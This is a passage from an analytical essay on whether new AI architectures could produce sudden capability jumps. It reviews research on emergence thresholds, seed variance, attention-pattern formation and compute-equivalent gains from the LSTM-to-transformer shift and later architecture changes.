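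Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong ones 0.01. The correct option has 40 percent of the total, the largest share, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 0.04, one wrong option 0.05 and the other two 0.01 each. The log-probability of the correct option has improved by 0.69 nats, as a scaling law might predict, but the model now gets the question wrong and its Brier score has worsened from 0.48 to 0.63. Forecasting the score would therefore require forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. The team found that probabilities on right and wrong options tend to rise together, which might help, but at any given probability for the right option, those for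 the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project by Gadre and colleagues, who had proposed that a simple formula could predict test scores from pretraining loss. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, fitted such a formula closely. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to read, or rose suddenly in an S-shaped curve. The remaining 61 percent therefore includes tasks that were hard to forecast for any of these reasons, and is not the frequency of sudden jumps.

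Some of the irregularity came from the experiments themselves. Gadre's team and a second project both tested models on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, but with different numbers of answer options. Scores rose and fell in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range, while a wider range revealed one. A flat line can therefore result from a narrow range of losses, even when the ability does improve as loss falls.

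The text on which researchers measure the loss matters too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. At the same loss on C4, both groups had the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. When the loss was measured on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared much better, even at a worse loss. The loss at which any threshold appeared would therefore have depended on the text used to measure it. The study draws on only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might make forecasts of test scores from loss reliable.

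### Scales without equal units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disputes an assumption behind this debate, that one can recognise a jump on sight. Comparing the sizes of two gains requires a scale with equal units, such as Celsius, where a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units. If you score 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and someone else scores 4, this suggests that you are better at mathematics, but not that you are 50 percent better.

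The clearest example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Lewis gives 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. That gain of 426 minutes is larger than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings. Lewis estimates that each doubling corresponds to about six percentage points on METR's tests, so the gain in raw score is about eight points. Whether the release looks like an enormous jump or an ordinary one therefore depends on which of these measures is used.

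The same goes for the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The index assumes an S-shaped curve between capability and benchmark score, so that going from 27 to 50 percent is one unit and going from 50 to 88 percent is two. Another curve could fit the data about as well and give different units. Lewis also finds that benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong from weak models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which could make steady progress look faster. The index and the time horizon both began rising faster in 2024, and he suspects this may be a shared artefact of measurement, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

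Pretraining loss has exact units, but Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which we can measure to the millisecond without learning how much cleverer one person is than another. So a small improvement in loss is a small improvement in prediction, and it doesn't correspond to any fixed change in ability.

This criticism affects jumps more than thresholds. Stretching the score axis can bend or straighten the trend used to judge a jump. A threshold depends only on a comparison with guessing, which stretching doesn't affect, although it does change how steep the rise beyond the threshold looks.

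### Forecasts and consequences

Much of the disagreement goes away once one separates whether a better metric would have forecast the ability from whether its consequences arrive suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues mainly address the first question, and Wei's point about exact correctness concerns the second, so both can be right about the same task. Suppose the probability that a model opens a certain digital lock rises smoothly from one in a million to one in two. A continuous metric would show the whole rise, and a careful developer could extrapolate it. The lock's owner would notice nothing for most of that time, then find the model opening the lock often.

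Scores can also rise on trend while the practical effects arrive quickly. Lewis thinks coding agents have already transformed software engineering, at least to a small degree, yet the time horizon for such work stayed on trend through Opus 4.5. One explanation he offers is that earlier models were already good enough, and that products and habits took time to catch up. If so, the sudden change came from products and habits rather than from the loss or the model.

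A smooth metric helps with safety only if someone measures it before the ability matters, and Wei observes that nobody has tested models on every possible task. A continuous score also needs something to measure against, such as the correct answer in arithmetic. There may be many ways to break into a network, so a low probability on the one route a tester wrote down is weak evidence about the model's chance of finding another. Testers can instead award credit for intermediate steps, but they have to guess which steps matter, and a model that has mastered nine of ten might take a week or several years to master the tenth.

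The re-scoring result therefore doesn't refute premise 3 in the form that matters for risk. Success at a dangerous task can still rise steeply as loss falls, whichever metric is used to predict it. Re-scoring might give warning of such a rise, but later work on multiple-choice scores and unreliable scaling shows that this is less likely than it seemed in 2023.

### The dispute in 2026

The dispute is unresolved. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) takes the middle position that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity of downstream scores but don't eliminate it. Berti and colleagues think that test curves alone can't settle the question, and would rather see evidence of a mechanism inside the network that appears along with the ability. Most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list haven't been examined this way. For somebody worried about dangerous abilities, though, a steep rise would matter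 even without an identified mechanism.

The largest comparison of released models found no sharp transitions. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Sun and Wang analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. Across twelve benchmarks, scores changed gradually with model size, and on some harder tests they declined among the largest models. This is good evidence against the idea that abilities appear at one fixed size, but weaker evidence against thresholds, because pooling thousands of models can hide thresholds that occur at different sizes. If ten model families each went from failure to success abruptly but at different sizes, their average score would still rise gradually.

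These comparisons also mix several causes. The larger models in a family were often trained on more text. For example, LaMDA's 137-billion-parameter version was trained on about five times as many tokens as its 29-billion-parameter version. Many released models were also trained further after pretraining, and Sun and Wang found a significant gap between those models and purely pretrained ones.

On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, although both had used more training compute. Something other than scale explains the difference. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data, with more code and more languages, or differences in architecture, such as the way PaLM splits numbers into digits. To tell which, they would have had to retrain the model many times, removing one difference each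 time, which they judged too expensive.

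## Controlled training runs: thresholds under continuous metrics

Researchers can remove most of these confounding differences by training new models that vary only in network size and amount of training. They save copies (checkpoints) during training and test them. These experiments support premise 3, although performance can rise gradually beyond a threshold, and the point at which a particular model crosses one depends partly on chance.

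### A threshold at a loss of 2.2

Du and colleagues trained 31 transformers on the same four-to-one mixture of English and Chinese text. Three, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and the team tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens. The twelve tests, six in each language, covered trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, what pronouns refer to, exam questions and mathematical word problems.

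When the team plotted scores against loss, models of all sizes followed the same curve on each test, but when it plotted scores against compute, the curves differed by size. On eight tests, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), GSM8K (school-level word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, enough to distinguish a model scoring 27 percent from one guessing at 25 percent.

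Schaeffer and colleagues blame apparent jumps on all-or-nothing metrics, such as accuracy on MMLU. Du and colleagues therefore re-scored the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One of these, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, began to improve at about the same loss as accuracy did.

The other metric, the Brier score, was already improving at losses above 2.2, which looked like a counterexample. But a model can improve its Brier score just by guessing less confidently, without becoming more accurate. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. The correct answers are spread evenly over the four options, so that is the best score for a model that ignores the question. The trained models beat 0.75 only once their loss had fallen below about 2.2.

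Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results that Schaeffer and colleagues had re-scored. They suspect that those Brier scores were divided by the number of options, because one score would otherwise be implausibly low for a small model. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on questions with two options, 0.19 on those with four and 0.16 on those with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The smooth improvement among the smaller models would then come from a change in how they guessed.

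The team reports no such check for the word problems, so the evidence under continuous metrics covers only the two exams. An answer to a word problem counts only if the final number is exactly right, and a model that solved one problem in 2,000 would score zero on GSM8K's 1,319 questions about half the time. Long answers also require many correct steps, so steady improvement on each step could by itself produce a flat stretch followed by a rise.

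### From a loss to a model size

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. For a fixed number of training tokens, Du and colleagues use a scaling law in which the reducible loss shrinks as a power of the number of parameters, N:

L(N) = L_inf + (N₀ / N)^α

N₀ and α are fitted constants. If an ability appears when L falls to η, one can solve for the smallest model that has it:

N at threshold = N₀ · (η − L_inf)^(−1/α)

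This would explain the jumps that Wei and colleagues plotted against model size. Model families with different data or training recipes have different constants, so they gain the same ability at different sizes.

The formula is a poor forecasting tool because the power −1/α magnifies small errors. For the Pythia models, α is 0.083, so the power is about −12. If the estimate of the reducible loss at the threshold is 5 percent too low, the predicted model size is about 1.8 times the correct size. η also has to be estimated from models that have already crossed the threshold.

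According to the formula, if the threshold stayed at the same loss η, an architecture that needs half the parameters to reach any given loss would have half the N₀ and so acquire the ability at half the size. Du and colleagues did not test whether η would be the same for a different architecture, since they used only one. They also used a single optimizer, and they caution that larger models may not bring further thresholds.

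### How steep the rise is

On all four tests with a threshold, scores climb gradually as loss falls below 2.2 nats, so the curve bends there but is never vertical. This makes a large difference to premise 4. If the irreducible loss is roughly 1.7 nats, which is close to the Chinchilla fit on a different body of text, the reducible loss at the threshold is about 0.5 nats. By the Chinchilla scaling law, a doubling of compute lowers that by about a tenth, or 0.05 nats. Suppose that MMLU accuracy rises by one point for every 0.01 nats below the threshold. A company whose model sits exactly at 2.2 and which then adopts an architecture worth a doubling of compute would go from 25 to 30 percent, which is a new ability but not a cause for alarm.

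The evidence for the bend also comes from few runs. All 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on the four tests, so the rise appears only in the checkpoints of three models, each trained once. Three BIG-bench tasks from the list by Wei and colleagues show similar bends, but only in the same three models. Other public models add little evidence. The largest Pythia model does no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta did not release the intermediate checkpoints of LLaMA, its family of open models.

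The four tests are very different, yet they share one threshold, which Du and colleagues think is due to their difficulty. The multiple-choice format can't explain it on its own, because RACE, a multiple-choice reading test with solved examples in the prompt, improved from the start. Other work suggests that abilities don't generally share a threshold. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracks how well a model learns English grammar during pretraining, using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. The score is a continuous metric, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. The pretraining loss fell smoothly, while different points of grammar improved at different checkpoints.

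The loss threshold of 2.2 cannot be applied to another developer's loss curve, because it is specific to one tokenizer and one mixture of English and Chinese text.

### Two thresholds in one task

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) used an artificial problem for a cleaner test in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*. They gave small transformers sequences of points in five dimensions, in which a hidden rotation or reflection turns each point into the next. Each input interleaves segments from several sequences, with a label at the start of each segment. When a label reappears, the model has to resume the sequence it belongs to. The score is the squared distance between the predicted point and the true one, so the metric is continuous.

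The task involved two abilities. The models learned early to continue a resumed sequence after seeing its first new point. Their error in predicting that first point from the label alone stayed high for more than ten million training examples and then dropped steeply. The metric can't be the reason for the drop, because it gave a smooth curve for a third skill, learning the rule of the first sequence in an input. The team also removed connections from one of the networks to find which ones each ability needed. Of about 33,000 connections, predicting the first point needed about 200 and predicting the second needed 40, with no overlap.

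Daniels and colleagues then repeated Du and colleagues' test. They trained models of four sizes and plotted both abilities, which are parts of a single task, against pretraining loss, also a squared error here. Larger models acquired the abilities after fewer training examples but at about the same loss as smaller ones, so loss predicted the abilities better than size did. The threshold was slightly above 0.1 for carrying on and around 0.065 for recalling from the label. In one version of the test, the smallest model acquired recall at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest, which is a wide gap on this scale.

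To test this on real language, the team used checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model had to translate from English to Spanish after seeing two solved examples, with the languages given the meaningless labels "X:" and "Y:". Its accuracy on the first token of the translation rose rather suddenly around training step 50,000, while accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. When the researchers used the labels "English:" and "Spanish:" instead, the gap between the two tokens disappeared. The model could already translate but couldn't yet work out from the examples that it should, so testing with only the first prompt would have dated its ability to translate much too late.

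### Hundreds of seeds

Du and colleagues trained each of their large models once. The one with 32 billion parameters used 2,048 graphics chips for 20 days, or about a million chip-hours, which is presumably why they didn't repeat the run. But two runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial parameters and the order of its data, can produce models with different abilities.

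In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of very small transformers. For one task, addition, they trained 200 networks at each size on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote their answers backwards and had some help keeping track of positions. At many sizes, some networks could add the longer numbers and others could not, with few in between.

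As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the share of runs that succeeded (meaning an accuracy above 20 percent) rose smoothly, and so did the average accuracy of the successful runs. If 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of runs succeed at five increasing sizes, a developer who trains one network of each size has a 27 percent chance of seeing the first success at the second size, 32 percent at the third and 22 percent at the fourth. The ability will seem to have arrived at whichever size succeeds first, even though the chance of success rose by the same amount at every step. With the same data and settings, Zhao and colleagues could find seeds for which the scores rose steadily with size and others for which they jumped.

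Averages can also be misleading. In a second task, counting from one number to another, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider because the number of successful runs fell and then rose. The successful runs improved steadily with width.

The two groups might have been an artifact of exact-match scoring, so the researchers switched to a continuous measure. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, then averaged these values over the sums. An ordinary average over tokens would hide the rare errors that make an answer wrong. The results still formed two groups.

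Even the underlying odds of success changed abruptly at a minimum network size. No run succeeded below that size, and a group of runs succeeded at it. For addition, the minimum was three layers when the researchers varied depth, and two attention heads per layer when they varied width. Attention heads work in parallel within each layer of a transformer, and each lets a token draw on earlier ones. On the counting task, single-layer networks never got beyond the lengths they were trained on, however wide they were. The typical run succeeded only at sizes well above the minimum, so a curve based on one run per size would overestimate the size the ability requires.

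The experiment on real language models is closer to the question of premise 3 but harder to interpret. The team replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of two of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with random values, then continued training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times with different random values. When 5 percent of the training text was MMLU, nearly all copies of the smaller model scored close to zero on the test. At 10 percent they split into two groups, and above 20 percent they all scored around 25 percent or better. The larger model scored around 25 percent or better in every run at 10 percent. The split at 10 percent also appeared in the loss on the answers, and a statistical test found a less than one in a thousand chance of seeing it in data with a single peak.

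But random guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU, and the copies near zero were failing to give a valid option at all. The groups therefore differed mainly in whether a model had relearned the answer format, and many models in the successful group were doing little more than guessing. The experiment also restarted only the top of a network that had already learned a great deal. It is good evidence that scores on a continuous metric can split into two groups in a real language model, but weak evidence that knowledge or reasoning splits this way.

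A third experiment avoids this problem because one of its two outcomes is a real grasp of grammar. Small transformers were trained from scratch to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fit both the English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. On test sentences where the rules disagree, three-layer networks clustered around 70 percent because they followed neither rule consistently. The six-layer networks were more consistent, and which rule they followed depended on the random seed. Most of the 80 scored 100 percent and a few scored zero.

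Across 80 seeds, the distribution of ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak, while the loss on MMLU answers was clustered. Two models with the same architecture and nearly the same pretraining loss can therefore differ in whether they have an ability. A threshold is better described as a range of loss over which the chance of having the ability rises. Suppose that one run in five has a dangerous ability at a certain loss. A developer who trains one model and tests it thoroughly will not find the ability four times out of five, but the next model with the same design and loss may have it.

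This doesn't necessarily contradict the single curves of Du and colleagues, because the two results are about different things. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average benchmark scores barely depended on the seed. The only outliers among the fifty runs were two of the largest models, both of which had sudden spikes in loss during training. But on individual questions, models that differed only in their seed agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A test with thousands of questions draws on many separate skills, so luck on each of them averages out, which doesn't happen when measuring a single skill.

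The Pythia runs can't show how models trained with different seeds behave at the thresholds of harder tests, because models of every size stayed at chance on four of the harder benchmarks.

### Learning where to look

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the same fifty models to study what changes inside a network when an ability appears. In one of their narrow tasks, the prompt gives a sequence ending in 9, then repeats it but stops after 8, and the model has to supply the 9. The ability counts as present once 9 is the model's most likely next token.

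Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models usually learned it earlier, though the time varied a good deal between seeds at the same model size. The researchers also tracked the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure. It stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1 percent of training.

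They attribute the jump to the network learning where to look. To repeat a sequence, some attention heads must find the earlier occurrence of the current token and others must pass along what came after it. Before the ability appeared, the heads spread their attention almost evenly, but afterwards they had sharp, recognisable patterns. To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the researchers recorded each head's attention pattern in the checkpoint after the jump and imposed it on the same head in the checkpoint before, leaving the rest of the earlier network unchanged. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads gave the earlier network most of the missing ability, so it already had the rest of what it needed.

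The choice of heads slightly inflates this result, because the team picked the 16 with the largest effect on the same prompt it used to measure the effect. But when it repeated the selection on different prompts for the task, the sets of heads overlapped almost five times as much as random sets would have. It also found the same sudden rise, and the same effect of transplanting, on three other tasks: completing a word seen earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people received something.

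If an ability depends on a known mechanism, researchers can watch for the parts of that mechanism as they form. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds and recorded when each learned to continue repeated sequences, which ranged from step 5,650 to step 7,400. A drop in training loss ranked the 30 runs in the right order, but it typically came only 50 steps before the ability, too late to be much use as a warning. The formation of an attention head that looks at the previous token, a known building block of the ability, gave the same ranking 975 steps ahead.

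Howe also built a case in which the better signal fails. In an artificial language where looking at the previous token is useful for other reasons, the previous-token head appeared in all ten networks that had no way of learning to continue repeated sequences. A rule that combined the head with an early trace of the behaviour itself gave no false alarms. The method requires knowing the mechanism beforehand, and nobody knows the mechanism for most abilities that would worry a government.

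### An architecture that learns the pattern sooner

Real text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues used puzzles that have one. In the first, the network is given 16 random bits and must output 16 more. Each output bit depends on whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even, and those three stay the same throughout training. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding them. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and fell abruptly each time the network found the bits for another output. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right positions, the network learned the puzzle almost at once.

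Longer inputs made the search much harder. With 8 bits the network could learn any version of the puzzle, but with 32 it learned almost none within 10,000 steps. The same happened with a second puzzle, in which each cell in a row depends on its neighbours in the previous row, under a rule the network has to infer from the rows so far. Lengthening the rows turned a smooth learning curve into a long plateau followed by a drop, and at 512 cells no network made any progress without the nudge.

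The team then changed the architecture. MLP-Mixer, originally designed for images, has no attention and combines information from different positions using learned weights that are the same for every input. On the first puzzle, it learned the pattern about ten times as efficiently as a transformer. When the input grew to 32 bits, it still made progress while the transformer and five other architectures stayed at their starting loss. Those five, which included Mamba (a state-space model) and xLSTM (a modern version of the LSTM), did worse than the transformer on both puzzles. MLP-Mixer also did worse than the transformer on the second puzzle.

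A change of design took a network from no progress to real progress on the same data and task, which is the most direct hint in these experiments that a new architecture can move a threshold. Smaller design changes also had large effects. On the first puzzle, transformers with more and narrower heads did better, but adding layers made them worse, and networks with 8 or 12 layers could not solve it at all. More layers helped on the second puzzle.

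However, the puzzle suits MLP-Mixer unusually well. The positions that matter are the same for every input, so a fixed set of weights can store them, whereas in ordinary text the relevant earlier word may be anywhere. Baherwani and colleagues point out that attention patterns that depend on the content may behave differently. The result also concerns how much training an ability needs. The loss on the puzzle is itself the score, so there's no separate pretraining loss to compare, and the experiment can't show whether a new architecture would acquire a language ability at a higher or lower loss than a transformer.

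It does suggest how a model might gain such an ability with almost no change in its loss. Suppose a model with a new design learned one useful attention pattern much sooner than a transformer would, and was otherwise no better. If that pattern helped on only one token in a million, then by the arithmetic of Michaud and colleagues it would lower the average loss by an amount too small to see.

Training data, as well as architecture, can make a pattern appear earlier. In a small experiment with four seeds, Baherwani and colleagues trained models of 160 million parameters first on artificial data and then on ordinary text. These models learned to repeat words from earlier in a text sooner than models trained only on ordinary text, but the artificial data had no consistent effect on continuing numbered lists.

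### From small networks to frontier models

The largest models in the seed experiments on attention have 410 million parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Current open models can have a thousand times as many parameters and train on 70 times as much text. The experiments also involve abilities, such as repeating a sequence, that every commercial model has had for years. Small runs can establish that a mechanism exists, because researchers can repeat them and intervene in them, and attention patterns very likely still matter in larger transformers. But researchers can't use these runs to predict the loss at which a frontier model will learn to find a serious software flaw.

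Luck with the random seed might matter less at larger scale. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, fewer runs failed as the networks grew, and on some tasks the failures disappeared. If that holds for frontier models, the seed should make little difference on tasks well within their reach. But the abilities that people worry about are the newest ones, at the edge of what a model can do, and there the seed may matter for a large model as it does for a small network learning to add. There is little direct evidence. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes the largest experiment of this type, in which a team trained a model with 7 billion parameters ten times from different seeds. Zhao and colleagues cite it as evidence that performance on unfamiliar kinds of data still varies between runs at that size.

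Small runs also raise a doubt about testing during training. A change that takes 0.7 percent of a run would take about 15 hours in a 90-day run. A developer who tests a checkpoint every week would see the ability absent one week and present the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, also concludes that tests of intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model, and that scaling laws fitted to small models give limited insight into large ones.

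That conclusion is strongest for abilities that depend on a single pattern. Breaking into a company's network takes many skills, and a model is likely to learn them at different times, so its partial successes should increase over a longer period. The model could still learn the last missing skill within hours.

A better test is now possible. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of open models, four of which were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. These four range from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, and their loss curves are nearly identical after normalisation. The team has released about 70 checkpoints of each, so anyone with enough chips to run them could plot exam scores against loss, as Du and colleagues did, for models trained on several times as much text.

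The result would have to be interpreted cautiously. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 team's pretraining text are synthetic, and the mixture includes worked mathematics and question-and-answer material, which might make the thresholds on exams and word problems appear earlier. Each model size was also trained only once, so a bend in one model's curve could be due to its random seed.

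## Ablation studies: how much a new architecture lowers loss

The controlled runs support the idea of thresholds, but a threshold matters to the argument only if a new architecture can move a model past it. That depends partly on how much new architectures lower loss (premise 1). Most recent changes lower loss as much as using 1.1 to 2 times the compute would, which is equivalent to a few months of ordinary progress. The move from the LSTM to the transformer had a far larger effect, with estimates ranging from about 7 to several hundred times the compute.

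### From compute to loss

Ablation studies usually report a compute-equivalent gain, here called m. Since such a gain acts like a multiplication of the compute, and reducible loss falls as C^(−g), at equal budgets

new reducible loss = old reducible loss × m^(−g)

Published values of g vary with the text, the tokenizer and the treatment of the irreducible loss. The two exponents of the Chinchilla law give a g of 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or 0.154, when compute is split optimally between parameters and tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured value of 0.093 for small transformers trained on web text. The table uses both values. Its last column assumes a reducible loss of 0.5 nats, the rough figure used earlier for the models of Du and colleagues at their threshold.

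| Compute-equivalent gain | Cut in reducible loss, g = 0.093 | Cut in reducible loss, g = 0.154 | Fall in loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2% | 3% | 0.01–0.02 |
| 2 | 6% | 10% | 0.03–0.05 |
| 10 | 19% | 30% | 0.10–0.15 |
| 77 | 33% | 49% | 0.17–0.24 |

If MMLU accuracy rises by one point for every 0.01 nats that loss falls below the threshold, as in the earlier illustration, a gain of 1.25 adds one or two points and a gain of 77 adds about twenty.

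Papers report gains in different ways. *SMELT* (2026), on transformers that run the same layers several times, gives the fraction of compute saved, which is 1 − 1/m for a gain of m, so a gain of 1.5 appears as 33 percent. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which compares transformers with designs that mix attention and recurrent layers, includes a savings factor measured in training tokens at a fixed model size. Percentage cuts in loss are also ambiguous, because they can refer to reducible or total loss. A 6 percent cut in a reducible loss of 0.5 is a 1.4 percent cut in a total loss of 2.2.

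### From the LSTM to the transformer

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as 22,000 times more compute would have. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain this estimate by rebuilding it from its parts.

In one ablation study, researchers started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats. Normalising the signal before each layer's computation instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A modern optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters) reduced it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding token positions by 1.44, and a newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) by 1.17. Switching between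 common learning-rate schedules changed the compute needed by less than 5 percent.

These gains do not multiply. Four changes made since 2017 should have made a transformer 3.55 times as efficient with compute, but one with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. Comparing individual training curves, without the fitted scaling laws, gives 2.7. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts of a modern network work better together, so that removing one does more harm than replacing them all with their older counterparts. A developer who combines the gains from separate ablation papers will therefore overestimate the total improvement.

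In the second set of experiments, the team trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to each family, with an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Switching from an LSTM to a transformer therefore raised the exponent much more than the changes made to transformers between 2017 and 2023.

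The efficiency gain varies because the two curves have different slopes. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 nats and 29 times as efficient at 4.4 nats. Extrapolated to the compute that developers were using in 2017, the gain is about 77. The fitted exponents imply that the gain grows with compute C roughly as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. On the same curves, replacing an LSTM with a transformer at 2017 compute budgets would have cut the loss from about 3.8 nats to about 3.2, a much larger reduction than any later design change has produced.

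For a 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 floating-point operations, the extrapolated gain from the transformer is 352-fold. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data multiplies this by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, and the transformer accounts for 72 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. The total is a factor of 6.5 short of 22,000, and the team suggests that better data, better tokenizers or errors in its exponents could explain the gap.

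The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiment, whose largest transformer took about 2 × 10^17 operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, some 60,000 times fewer than the 2023 budget. If the gap between the two exponents is up to a quarter wider or narrower, and the curves stay fixed at 10^16 operations, the total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, quotes gains of 6, 28 and 91 from an earlier version, while the later one has 7.9, 29 and 77.

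The models were also poor predictors by current standards. A loss of 5.3 nats is a perplexity of 200, against 9 for the loss of 2.2 at which Du and colleagues saw exam scores begin to rise. All the training text came from one collection of web pages, in passages of 128 tokens. Such short passages probably understate the transformer's advantage, since it uses distant context better than an LSTM does. But Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. They tried only eight learning rates per model size, which is a serious concern. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that, for models of a similar size, a search over 16 configurations was too small to reveal any scaling law, and only 256 gave an accurate one. The transformer exponent agrees with other published work, but there is no such check on the LSTM exponent,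 and the extrapolation depends on the difference between the two.

### Why the estimates range from 7 to 60

Ho and colleagues gathered published and new test results for more than 200 language models on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English, and fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the year of publication. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to compute and the rest to algorithms. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years.

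To isolate the transformer's effect, they assumed that it multiplies the reducible loss by a constant. Across 103 transformers and 127 other models, their best estimate was that it lowers the reducible loss by 4.6 percent, equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute (interval 3.3 to 45.7). These figures imply a scaling exponent of only 0.024 for loss against compute. A likely reason the exponent is so low is that most of their fits leave out the irreducible loss and so treat the whole loss as reducible.

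Their 7.2 doesn't confirm the 7.9 from the LSTM experiments, because the two figures describe very different scales. Ho and colleagues calculated theirs for a budget of 10^25 operations, and got 6.6 for 10^22. Near 10^22, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of 352, about fifty times as large. Most of the difference probably comes from Ho and colleagues' statistical model, which gives transformers and LSTMs the same exponents and so can hardly represent a gain that grows with compute. Since budgets grew over the same years, some of the growth in the gain would end up in the model's term for the year.

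The figure of about 60 comes from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. Gundlach and colleagues attribute it to Ho and colleagues, who were quoting that study. In it, a transformer from 2017 matched a translation model from 2014 on an English-to-French test with 61 times less compute. This measurement covers one task and includes the effect of everything that changed between the two systems.

I would not average these numbers, because they answer different questions.

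For sudden jumps, the relevant gain is the one at the budget of the next large training run, and that gain is also the hardest to measure.

### Recent changes

No architectural change since 2017 has lowered loss nearly as much as the transformer did. Several recent ones alter the residual connections, through which each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers use. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain sum with a learned weighted sum, so that a layer can draw more on some earlier layers than on others. Its model matches the loss of a baseline trained with 1.25 times the compute. Raschka, in a piece with the same title, calls the improvements "consistent (but modest)" and puts the training overhead at about 4 percent.

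*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) extends Attention Residuals and compares the new version with competing methods at four model sizes. To reach the same loss, a standard transformer needs 1.58 times as much compute as the new version, 1.35 times as much as the original Attention Residuals, and 1.30 times as much as manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which carry several running totals in parallel. At the largest size, the three methods cut the total training loss by 2.7, 1.8 and 1.6 percent, respectively. Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, but the paper's estimate for Attention Residuals is close to the one from its inventors.

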